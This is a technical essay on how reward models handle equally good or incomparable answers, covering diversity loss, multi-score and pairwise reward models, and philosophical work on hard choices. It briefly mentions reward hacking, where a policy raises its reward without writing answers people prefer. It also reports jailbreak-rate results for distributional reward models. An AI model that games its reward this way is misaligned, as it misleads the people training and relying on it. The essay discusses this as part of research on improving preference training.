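Ordinary training with a scalar reward model made answers about 12% less varied in meaning but more varied in wording. The number of distinct kinds of answer fell by less than the standard error of about 0.25. The policy did not collapse as it did in the task with 1 and 2. The optimal policy may be as concentrated as the formula implies, but training that stops early can leave the trained policy far from it.

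MARA's results are also mixed. Its forward-KL version, which measures the distance from the reference model in the opposite direction, produced the most distinct kinds of answer, but neither version restored the starting model's variety of meaning. The experiment didn't establish which answers people found equally good, so some of the lost variety may have been worse answers.

### Similar answers from many models

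For Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues studied finished models on a much larger scale. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, and each model answered every request 50 times. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

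Different models also wrote similar responses. Average similarities between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the researchers reported two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They call the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute both the clusters and the baseline. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 more recent models, and three clustering methods all found more than two groups. A language model then labeled what each answer compared time to, which was a river in 80.5% of answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers from the original study, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. So the description of two clusters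 was wrong, but the answers were at least as concentrated as it suggested.

Time was also an unusually favorable example. Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics in advance, and time had the least diverse answers by the original study's measure of similarity within a model.

Their objection to the baseline is more important. The baseline pairs answers to different requests, which share no topic, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same request that use different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief stealing hours. The median similarity of such pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72. The table compares how often pairs exceeded two similarity thresholds.

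| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, labeled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, separated by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All answers, as reported in the original study | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. High similarity was still two to three times as common in the original study as in the stricter baseline. That ratio may be inexact because the study's text describes its percentages as shares of pairs, while its chart seems to show averages for each request. One version of the original paper now describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline, which concedes much of the objection.

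Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one for three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that makes the comparison most of the time may be reproducing a common human habit. A human sample would show how much of the concentration in the models' answers is also present in people's.

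Jiang and colleagues also don't compare the models with their versions from before preference training, which is the more serious omission for judging the effect of reward gaps. If a reference model already used the river in 80% of its metaphors, training on exactly tied rewards would leave that share unchanged. If it used the river half the time, an average gap of only 0.14 in the river's favor would raise the share to 80% at a penalty strength of 0.1. That gap could come from a fault in the reward model or from annotators who like rivers. Any of these explanations could fit the trained models' answers, and Jiang and colleagues say a full causal analysis was beyond the scope of their study.

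### Tracing uniform answers back to reward gaps

A developer with access to the training process could settle the question for a particular model. The developer would start with prompts for which careful readers had judged two kinds of answer equally acceptable, then record the reference model's split, the reward gap and the trained policy's split on each. According to the formula,

change in log odds = reward gap / β

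If false gaps cause the narrowing, the model should shift further toward the higher-scoring answer on prompts with larger gaps. If the shift grows less with the gap than the formula predicts, that would suggest training stopped well before the optimum. With group-normalised training, the developer would use the gap after normalisation.

That comparison still shows only a correlation, because whatever makes the reward model favor an answer might also make the answer easier to learn. To isolate the effect of the score gaps, the developer would train a second policy from the same reference model, setting the scores of the two acceptable kinds of answer equal and changing nothing else. Any difference in variety between the two policies, beyond what repeated runs produce by chance, would be an effect of the gaps. If the second policy kept the reference model's skew, the skew came from earlier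 training. If it became more skewed despite the tied scores, the likely cause would be that common answers gain an advantage during training, as A did in the example with unusable text.

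## Reward models that give more than one number

A developer can set two scores equal by hand only for answers that careful readers have already judged. For new answers, the reward model's output has to show whether two answers are equally good. Researchers have proposed giving each answer a vector, a distribution of scores, or several scores that must agree. Others have proposed scoring pairs or whole sets of answers. Each proposal fixes a problem with using a single number. But reinforcement learning usually needs one number per answer, and reducing the output to one number brings back part of the original problem.

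### Vectors learned from four labels

Drago and colleagues, who want annotators to have separate "indifferent" and "incomparable" labels, also propose a model that learns from them. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one number per objective, such as warmth and wit. For a pair of answers, it takes the gap on each objective and computes a score for each of the four labels. Write S for the sum of the gaps and D for their spread, which is the square root of the summed squared distances between the gaps and their average. The scores are

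first answer better: S / 2

second answer better: −S / 2

indifferent: α

incomparable: γD + β

Here α and β set how readily the annotator uses the last two labels. The conflict sensitivity, γ, sets how strongly a conflict between objectives pushes her toward "incomparable". The probability of a label is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials.

The table uses the warmth and wit numbers from earlier (A is 3 and 1, A+ is 4 and 2, B is 1 and 3), with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.

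| Pair | Gaps | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and a paraphrase of A | 0, 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| A and B | 2, −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| A+ and A | 1, 1 | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| A+ and B | 3, −1 | 13% | 2% | 8% | 78% |

The summed gap is zero for both of the top two pairs, so a scalar model that added warmth and wit would treat them alike. The two-score model makes "indifferent" the most likely label for the paraphrases and "incomparable" by far the most likely for A and B. It also reproduces the small improvement test, since A+ beats A but is still incomparable with B. The model also handles B+, which scores 2 and 4, correctly.

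The numbers can be hard to interpret because the model may rate "incomparable" as the most likely outcome even when one answer scores higher on every objective. For example, if one answer leads another by 4 on warmth and 0.5 on wit, the model with γ = 1 gives "incomparable" a 51% chance and "first better" only 41%. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, γ must be below about 0.71 to guarantee that a clear preference is more likely than incomparability whenever one answer leads on both. With more than three objectives, no value of γ provides this guarantee while also meeting their basic requirements.

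Choosing a smaller γ still leaves the labels ambiguous. Gaps of 5.75 and −1.25 with γ = 0.5 give exactly the same four probabilities as gaps of 4 and 0.5 with γ = 1. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether the answer is better on both objectives or gives up some wit for a lot of warmth. The labels determine the sum of the two gaps, but the size of the conflict depends on the γ the developer picked.

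With three or more objectives the ambiguity is much worse, because the model uses only the sum and the spread of the gaps. Gaps of 2, −1 and −1 have the same sum and spread as gaps of about 1.73, −1.73 and 0, and a rotation turns one set into the other. Infinitely many such rotations, applied to every answer at once, leave every prediction unchanged, so a developer who later wanted fewer jokes couldn't tell which number to lower.

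Training is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their basic requirements for the four labels has a convex loss, meaning one whose value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. In the example, the loss for the label "incomparable" is about 0.20 when the gaps are 2 and −2 or −2 and 2, but 1.54 at the midpoint, where both gaps are zero. Training can therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" labels and doesn't shrink with more data. This is a real drawback in the simple linear models they analyse, but it probably matters less for a neural network, whose loss isn't convex in its weights anyway.

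The method requires a known number of objectives and has been demonstrated only in a GridWorld, a toy environment in which an agent moves between squares. Nobody seems to have used it to train a reward model for a language model. A developer who did would still have to combine the vector's numbers into one reward. Adding the two numbers gives 4 for A, 6 for A+ and 4 for B, so training would favor A+ over B even though the model predicts that readers can't rank them.

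### Several scores that must agree

Wang proposes keeping scalar reward models but using several of them, each with slightly different weights on the objectives. If every model ranks the same answer first, the system treats that answer as best. If the rankings conflict, the system treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury.

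Suppose A now scores 7 for warmth and 5 for wit, and B scores 5 for warmth and 7 for wit. One model weights warmth at 0.6 and wit at 0.4, and the other reverses the weights.

| Opening | Warmth, wit | Model favoring warmth | Model favoring wit | Verdict against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5, 7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | |
| A | 7, 5 | 6.2 | 5.8 | Split |
| A with a small repair | 7.5, 5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | Split |
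| A with a large repair | 8.5, 5 | 7.1 | 6.4 | Better than B |

Both models prefer either repaired version to A, so the small repair passes the small improvement test. If the repair is large enough, both models also prefer the repaired version to B, as they should if A is only roughly level with B. This is the set of utilities described earlier, with one utility per model.

The result depends heavily on the range of weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the warm opening beats B once its warmth passes 8. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its warmth would have to pass 23, so no gain in warmth alone would be enough on a ten-point scale. Someone has to decide which weights to allow, and if a developer chooses too wide a range, the system will classify almost every comparison as hard.

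Requiring exact ties also makes equality hard to detect. Wang says the models will agree on "equality" when two options are completely identical. In the example, two different weightings can both produce a tie only if the answers match on warmth and on wit. This condition works for "red" and "green" as colors of the rainbow, but it excludes a reader who trades warmth against wit at a fixed rate and finds two unlike openings exactly equal. Trained models also make errors. If ten models each misjudge a pair of paraphrases by a small independent amount, they will all score the same paraphrase higher only about once in 512 pairs, and the system will classify nearly all the other pairs as hard choices. A developer could count a pair as equal when every model's score gap is smaller than its typical gap between paraphrases, but in the table above that threshold would have to be below 0.4 to keep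 A and B from counting as equal.

Developers already use groups of reward models to measure uncertainty. Models trained on different samples of data may disagree because none of them has learned the right answer, whereas Wang's models disagree because no single set of weights is right, even with full information. Disagreement is calculated the same way in both cases, so a developer has to know why the models differ before interpreting it.

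It may be possible to learn the separate rankings instead of choosing weights by hand. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied repeated comparisons made by language models, which sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models and found that several consistent orderings predicted the choices better than one noisy ordering. This is encouraging for the statistical approach, but the choices came from language models, and an ordering can fit someone's choices without being one that a reasonable person could hold. Wang's proposal is conceptual, and Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

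### Why a Pareto front is not enough

A simpler idea is to score warmth and wit separately and list the Pareto front, which is the set of answers that no other available answer beats. One answer beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A and B are both on the front, since each leads on one quality. Two answers can both be on the front without being incommensurable.

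Wang shows why this fails with a consumer choosing between two bundles of fruit, one with 3 apples and 4 oranges and the other with 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither has more of both, so both are on the front. But the consumer may prefer one, may be exactly indifferent, or may be unable to rank them. The same is true of the eulogies with warmth and wit scores of 7, 5 and 5, 7:

- A reader who trades warmth for wit one to one finds them exactly equal.
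- A reader who cares twice as much about warmth gives A 19 and B 17, so A is clearly better.
- A reader with no fixed rate of exchange may find them incommensurable.

The front is the same for all three readers because it depends only on the scores for each quality, not on how each reader weighs them. It is still useful for discarding answers. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, used the front to drop any policy that another beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

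The unanimity rule differs from a Pareto front over warmth and wit, though both require one answer to lead on every number. Each of Wang's models scores the eulogy as a whole, already weighing warmth against wit. If every permissible weighting favors A, all the models score A higher, even though B is wittier. A Pareto front can't rank A above B, because B leads on wit.

### Distributions of scores

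Readers may also score the same answer differently, and several researchers want the reward model to represent this variation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the approach to deal with "hidden context". This is anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who she is or which criterion she applied.

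Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each answer's average share of votes against the others. This explains the earlier fit to the three openings, where A+ averages 75%, B 47.5% and A 27.5%. The model scores B between the other two even though readers split evenly between B and A. Borda count also ignores how much people care. In one of the paper's examples, most users of a college-advice chatbot are well off and mildly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students. The reward model learns to score that information low, even if it matters enormously to those who need it. The paper also proves that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

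Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and gives the chance that A beats B as

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced scores.

They tested both on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and the other half asked which was less harmful. The labels didn't record which question the annotator had answered. In the mean-and-variance model, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture revealed that its labels combined two criteria.

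The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of them. The rate fell to 13.4% with the version that uses a row of scores, when each answer was judged by its 1st percentile instead of its average. Accuracy on helpfulness was similar, at 66.2% against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Judging answers this way makes sense when a low score means danger. For the eulogies, it would create a new false preference, because an opening that some families love and others dislike would lose to one that everybody finds acceptable.

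Distributions don't solve the eulogy problem. Suppose half the readers score the openings by the earlier warmth numbers and half by the wit numbers. A gets 3 from the first half and 1 from the second, B gets 1 and 3, and a paraphrase of A gets 3 and 1. All three have the same distribution, so the output can't distinguish B from the paraphrase. The repaired opening, A+, gets 4 and 2, so every reader prefers it to A. But the formula above draws the two scores independently, as though different readers had judged the two answers, so it would predict that A+ beats A only 75% of the time.

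Normal distributions can fit the three openings exactly if B's spread is about 18 times as wide as the others', but they fail once B+ is added. If readers prefer each repaired opening to its original 95% of the time, the formula must predict a preference of at least 88% either for A+ over B or for B+ over A. Recording which reader gave each score would avoid this, but the model would then have one scoring function per type of reader, which is close to Wang's proposal.

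Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons can't show whether a spread is large or small in absolute terms, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They prove that two additional yes-or-no labels per answer, each for whether it passes a quality threshold, are enough to fix this. Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 2. If 98% of readers call A acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 1. If 84% call B acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is also 2 but its standard deviation is about 2, so readers disagree more about B.

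In experiments on four datasets, this method predicted preferences better than other models and improved the policies trained on it. But the threshold labels came from applying fixed cutoffs to a single score from another reward model or a language-model judge. These labels don't record whether people disagree about an answer, so the learned spreads may partly measure how predictable the automatic score was.

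*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the most flexible version so far. Its model starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps until a score remains, as image generators do. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores for the same answer, which can cluster around several values. On answers that several people had rated for helpfulness, the scores fell into separate regions more often when the raters disagreed more. This happened for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings.

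The trend is real, but it would be a poor way to detect disagreement. Ratings differed by two or more points on about 43% of the answers, so only about 53% of the answers with separate clusters would be ones that people disagreed about. Zhang and colleagues got a similarly modest result when they used distributional models to identify disputed pairs.

The samples were more useful for spotting unreliable decisions. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of pairs whose score distributions overlapped most, accuracy on the remaining helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer could have a person judge the pairs set aside. To train the policy, however, the researchers averaged the samples into one number, which discards the clusters and puts A, A+ and B back on one scale. The policy scored slightly higher on a conversation test than one trained with a scalar model, 74.8 against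 73.6.

### Scores for pairs

A reward model can also read two answers together and score the pair, so it doesn't have to place every answer on one scale. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a vector. The model combines two vectors into a score with an antisymmetric rule, so swapping the answers reverses the score's sign. The usual logistic function turns the score into a probability.

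The simplest such rule with four numbers per answer is

s(X, Y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ + x₃y₄ − x₄y₃

and it fits all four openings:

| Opening | Vector |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 2.94, 0, 0 |
| A+ | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 2.94 |
| B+ | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The model scores A+ against A at 2.94, which predicts a 95% preference for A+, and it gives B+ against B the same score. It scores every pair of a warm opening and a wry one at 0, which predicts 50%. No scalar model can produce all of these scores. A and B still get the same pair score as two paraphrases of A, but the model's other predictions distinguish the two cases. It predicts that A+ beats a paraphrase of A 95% of the time and B only 50% of the time, so a developer can run the small improvement test on the model's own predictions. The training data would have to include comparisons of that kind, which few datasets do.

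Most researchers instead want pair scores because they can represent preferences that form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that the combined judgements of many people often form such cycles, while a scalar reward forces a consistent ranking. It also warns that pairwise models remain open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without writing answers that people prefer.

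The policy still needs a reward for each answer. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which uses annotators' judgements to train agents that respect privacy, scores every pair of answers in a batch from −2 to 2. It scores each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. An answer's reward is its average margin over the others. Jia and colleagues, whose rubric judge also compares pairs, compare each answer only with one reference drawn at random from the batch, which takes 7 comparisons instead of 28 for a batch of eight.

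Suppose a judge gives A+ one point over A and calls both level with B. The table shows the rewards under each method.

| Method | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the other answers | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A as the reference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A+ as the reference | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B as the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging puts B halfway between the other two, which only matches the best a scalar model could have done. With a single reference, the rewards depend on which answer is drawn as the reference. If it is A, B scores below A+. If it is A+, B scores above A. If it is B, the repair adds no reward. The judge's verdicts were all correct, and the false gaps come entirely from converting them into one reward per answer.

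### Rewards for sets of answers

None of these methods can represent a developer's preference for variety, because variety is a property of a group of answers. *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses set reinforcement learning to train models that explore different lines of reasoning. This method gives one reward to a whole group of sampled answers, so every answer in the group receives the same training signal.

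Suppose a pair of eulogies earns 2 points if it contains both tones and 1 point if both have the same tone. A policy that writes warm openings with probability p then expects

1 + 2p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.5, so the even mix comes out ahead of both pure policies.

A shared signal doesn't show which answer made the group good. *SPIRAL* (2026), which trains models to search for solutions and combine them, credits each answer with the average value of the sets that include it. Its objective doesn't measure diversity, but its credit rule is easy to apply to the eulogies. In a batch with three warm openings and one wry one, mixed pairs are worth 2 and all-warm pairs are worth 1, so the six possible pairs average 1.5. The wry opening averages 2 because it appears only in mixed pairs, while each warm one averages 1.33. Training therefore makes the rarer tone more common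 until the batch is evenly split.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the model write several distinct answers in a single response, and the reward counts how many are on a list of valid answers. This suits a question like naming the colors of the rainbow, and the user sees the alternatives. No such list exists for eulogies, so a developer would need a judge to decide which openings are acceptable and which count as different.

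A less drastic change is to keep one reward per answer and adjust it for novelty. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the rest of the batch. It multiplies the two instead of adding them because training on a sum can improve one while making the other worse. For example, a sum would reward an irrelevant recipe in a batch of eulogies for being different, but the product is zero if the recipe's quality score is zero.

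However, multiplying scores only makes sense if zero has a meaning, and in Bradley-Terry scores it doesn't. If a model scores two good openings −1, the more unusual one gets the lower product. Adding 100 to every score would also change the products. A developer would have to convert the scores to a positive scale, and the choice of scale would determine how much quality the policy gives up for variety. The paper also doesn't divide by the batch's standard deviation, because doing so amplifies noise, which is the problem described earlier with tiny gaps between equally good answers.

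Any errors in the underlying quality scores carry over into set rewards. Set rewards can keep wry openings in use, but they aren't evidence that a wry opening is as good as a warm one. If one tone really were better, rewarding variety would train the policy to write worse eulogies.

### Whether to score values separately at all

Several of these methods start by scoring warmth and wit separately. One objection in principle is that if two values share no unit, a score of 3 for one can't be compared with a score of 2 for the other, so any formula that combines them relies on an invented exchange rate. The formula may work on familiar prompts and fail on new ones where nobody has considered the trade-off. On this view, annotators should compare whole answers by how well they serve one overall aim, taking all the relevant values into account.

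Chang's point that things without a shared unit of value can still be easy to rank supports part of this. In one of her examples, a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket, though justice and mercy can't be measured in the same unit. So a reader may be able to say which eulogy is better without working out how much warmth equals a given amount of wit. Asking for the overall verdict avoids a formula the reader never used.

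The case for separate scores is mostly practical. In the jailbreak experiment, a reward model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on the mixture. It was useless for judging helpfulness (49.5% accuracy), so a second model would have to do that. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention training two models and explicitly combining them as one possible solution, but note that this requires knowing which question each annotator answered. Separate verdicts are also easier to inspect, which is one reason Jia and colleagues use them. But they partly share the objection, because they distrust adding up absolute scores and ask only which answer is better on each criterion.

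The jailbreak figures don't refute the objection, because no annotator in that dataset gave an overall verdict. The mixture combined two sets of narrow judgements, which is closer to the method being objected to. But when a reader can't rank A and B overall, forcing an overall verdict hides the conflict, while separate scores at least show that one is warmer and the other wittier.

The objection is strongest against a single fixed formula. It is much weaker against a range of permissible weights, because the developer doesn't have to claim that any one set of weights is correct, or against separate scores used only to understand a tie. A developer can also ask readers which answer is better overall, which is warmer and which is wittier. The overall judgments would show whether a proposed range of weights matches how readers judge answers.

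### What each method repairs

The table compares what the methods can represent before a developer reduces their output to one reward per answer.

| Method | Ranks all four openings correctly | Separates exact equality from incommensurability | Shows disagreement between readers | Rewards variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | No | No | No | No |
| Vectors from four labels (Drago and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if annotators use both labels correctly | No, disagreement can look like conflict within one reader | No |
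| Scalar models that must agree (Wang) | Yes, with a suitable range of weights | Only if equal answers match on every quality | Only if each model stands for a group of readers | No |
| Pareto front over separate qualities | Yes, but it misses clear preferences between answers that each lead on one quality | No | No | No |
| Score distributions (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | No, if it draws the scores independently | No | Yes, though the spreads need anchors | No |
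| Pair scores | Yes | Only by comparing both answers with a third | No | No |
| Set-level rewards | No, they depend on the quality scores beneath them | No | No | Yes |

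## Choosing when neither answer is better

A system that can tell when two answers are unranked still has to choose what to output. It should first discard any answer that is worse than another available one. Given A, A+ and B, it drops A because A+ is better, which leaves A+ and B. Tossing a coin between those two picks each half the time and never produces the clumsy phrase in A. Training on a single score couldn't achieve this at any penalty strength.

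### Six policies and three cases

The system could pick arbitrarily, for example by using whichever opening it generated first. It could randomise with fixed probabilities, show the user both openings, ask her a question, or follow a rule someone set in advance. Or someone could commit to one value, for example by deciding that warmth is what matters at this funeral, and use that value to settle this choice and later ones.

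Almost any of these works for a eulogy. An arbitrary pick doesn't make the eulogy worse, but it passes on the model's tendencies. If the model generates the warm opening first 80% of the time, four in five families will get it. Choosing each opening with equal probability corrects this, which matters more to the developer than to any one family. The granddaughter can compare both openings in perhaps half a minute, using what she knows about the mourners, so showing both is probably the best default for short creative texts. The developer shouldn't record her click as a preference, because she may have picked arbitrarily.

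When a user requests a eulogy, the system can ask her for a fact or a decision. Her answer to "Did his friends joke about the bus?" might show that one opening is better after all, while "Should it be warm or funny?" requires her to decide what matters. One question of the second kind is reasonable, but if the system asked about every sentence that could be either warm or funny, she would be doing much of the work of writing the eulogy.

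In Wang's driving example, there is no time to ask the passenger to choose. At every time step, a self-driving car picks the path with the lowest weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 56 metres in the two seconds a passenger might need to answer. Wang argues that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create severe hazards.

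Randomising is risky here too, because the car chooses again at each step. If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right are equally acceptable, a car that picks a side at random at each step may weave until it can no longer pass on either side. It has to pick once and keep to that choice, or follow a standing rule. Engineers already supply such a rule when they set the weights, mostly by trying them in test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. Unlike the car, the engineers have time to consult other people about the weights.

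In organ allocation, the hard choice is setting the rule, which then determines who gets each liver. One rule in the liver transplant study that Wang describes ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 34 and is 800 km away, and another has an urgency of 30 and is 100 km away. With a penalty of 1 point per 100 km, they score 26 and 29, so the nearer patient gets the liver. With half that penalty, they score 30 and 29.5, so the farther patient gets it.

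The researchers compared such rules by total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how transplants were spread across levels of severity. Policymakers should hold a public debate before choosing among the rules that no other rule beats, then have the system apply the chosen rule to everyone. They should do this rather than toss a coin because they aren't in a hurry and they owe a reason to the patients who lose out.

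| Policy | Eulogy opening | Driving | Rule for allocating organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick arbitrarily | Fine for one family, but repeats the model's habits across many | Only if the car keeps to its pick | No, patients are owed a reason |
| Randomise | Good, and keeps both tones in use | Once per manoeuvre | Not between rules, though perhaps between patients whom the rule ranks equally |
| Show several | Usually best | No time | Yes, as a shortlist for policymakers |
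| Ask | One question | No time | Yes, policymakers and the public |
| Standing rule | If the user has already stated a preference | Yes | This is what has to be chosen |
| Commit to a value | If the user cares enough | In advance, by engineers and regulators | Yes, by an accountable body |

Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes. The three cases support only part of this. The structure determines whether there is an unranked pair, but the stakes and available time explain why a coin toss suits the eulogy and not the transplant rule.

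### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman argues that hard choices limit machine decision-making because AI cannot and should not resolve them. His main example is an algorithm that must recommend job candidates fairly. He cites a survey that lists more than twenty-one definitions of fairness, and a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three appealing fairness conditions are in general incompatible.

A simpler pair of definitions shows how such conflicts arise. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, 50 are suitable in the first group and 20 in the second, and the algorithm identifies all of them correctly. If it recommends exactly the suitable people, every suitable applicant has the same chance of being recommended, but it recommends 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. If it recommends 35 people from each group, the recommendation rates are equal, but a suitable applicant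 has only a 70% chance in the first group, compared with 100% in the second.

Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can settle the matter. He follows Chang's view that a person facing a hard choice can commit to an option, which creates a new reason in its favor, or drift into one without committing to it. He calls it "unconscionable" to delegate to AI a choice that requires people to commit to an understanding of what matters to them.

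The proof of incompatibility doesn't establish parity, because two definitions can conflict even when one is better for the job. Goodman also argues that people can reasonably contest the concept of fairness forever, but that is evidence of disagreement, which may have an explanation other than parity. He is right that someone has to choose a definition before training, since the algorithm has nothing to optimise until then.

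Goodman's argument also restricts what a machine's pick can mean more than whether a machine may pick. If A+ and B are both acceptable, a system that writes B has made no mistake. Its pick doesn't make B the better opening for anyone, but the family didn't need it to. The restriction matters most when making the decision oneself is part of its value, as in choosing a career.

### Chang's proposal to hand hard choices back

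Chang wants developers to build systems that recognise hard choices. *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (The Dartmouth, 2024) reports her proposal to add a fourth output to "better", "worse" and "equally good". When the AI gives this output, it defers to a human. She calls this the parity model.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how the approach would work in recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system flags the choice for the hiring committee. The committee clarifies which values matter most, and its answer shapes both the outcome and how the algorithm works from then on. Chang's team is also prototyping an app that identifies a user's hard choices, explains the values at stake and asks for a commitment. The one-year project uses toy models, so it can't yet show whether a system can identify hard choices reliably.

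In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that letting the system toss a coin is never "intrinsically" permissible in a hard choice, meaning that how the options compare never justifies it. She thinks it is always intrinsically permissible when the options are incomparable, when it is vague which is better, or when the chooser is uncertain. But she also recognises extrinsic grounds, such as saving time. Her principle could therefore allow a coin toss between eulogies when the user is busy, but the justification would have to be the user's lack of time.

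So a designer who thinks A+ and B are incomparable may randomise freely, while one who thinks they are on a par needs a further reason. Readers' choices look nearly the same in both cases, so they would give a system little basis for choosing which rule to follow. Wang rejects the distinction for minor choices and considers it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between two holiday cities. An arbitrary pick seems right for the eulogies too.

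*Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, gives a stronger argument for deferring. The interviewer suggests that a system that ignores parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compares the system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but a person who always accepts them becomes the version of herself that her parents wanted.

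The comparison is persuasive for careers but much less so for a single paragraph. It is somewhat more persuasive when a person lets the same assistant settle hundreds of small matters of tone, because together they make up her style. A developer could address this by asking her about tone once and letting her change her answer later, which takes far less of her time than flagging every unranked pair. Chang accepts that her approach will be expensive.

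Updating the algorithm to fit the committee's answer also carries a risk. A committee may choose a productive candidate over a creative one because the meeting has run late, without committing to productivity. If the system then raises the weight on productivity, it will rank later candidates by a priority that nobody holds. The committee therefore needs a way to pick someone without changing the weights.

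### Whether a machine can commit

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that a robot can't make the commitment itself, because robots lack what philosophers call normative powers. A person who makes a promise creates a duty that didn't exist before. A robot can select one option over another, but its selection creates no new reason for acting.

They also doubt that people can make the commitment on the robot's behalf. Suppose that designers program it to choose P over R whenever the two are on a par. The robot then no longer treats that choice as hard, but it may still face a hard choice between P and R+, an improved version of R. It is also unclear whether the designers have the authority to commit for everyone affected. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare them to the builders of a faulty voting machine, who have power over the result but don't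 cast anyone's vote. Users have more authority, but if they set general preferences in advance, new cases will raise the same problem, and if the robot asks them each time, it is no longer fully autonomous.

The eulogies show how hard it is to write a good rule in advance. A rule that covers only A and B doesn't settle the choice between A+ and B. Fixed weights settle both choices. With 40% of the weight on warmth and 60% on wit, and the usual scores for the two qualities, A gets 1.8, B gets 2.2 and A+ gets 2.8. The system then picks B over A and A+ over B, although the reader ranks neither pair. This is tolerable if everyone understands that the weights are a way to reach a decision, but the developer would be mistaken to think they show which opening is better.

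Laitinen and Sahlgren think parity would also make training data hugely complex, because the data would have to record it for pairs of options. This seems too pessimistic, since two numbers per answer were enough to reproduce the unranked pairs among the four openings. They end by suggesting a simpler possibility, that the robot could treat the options as good enough, flip a coin and move on. They say only that this deserves a closer look, but when the stakes are low it avoids most of the difficulties they raise.

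Wang calls the machine's inability to settle such cases the Resolution Problem. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means forming a preference where there was none, through deliberation and without learning anything new. Tossing a coin or applying fixed weights therefore selects an option without resolving the choice. People can resolve hard choices by reconsidering their goals. Some algorithms modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

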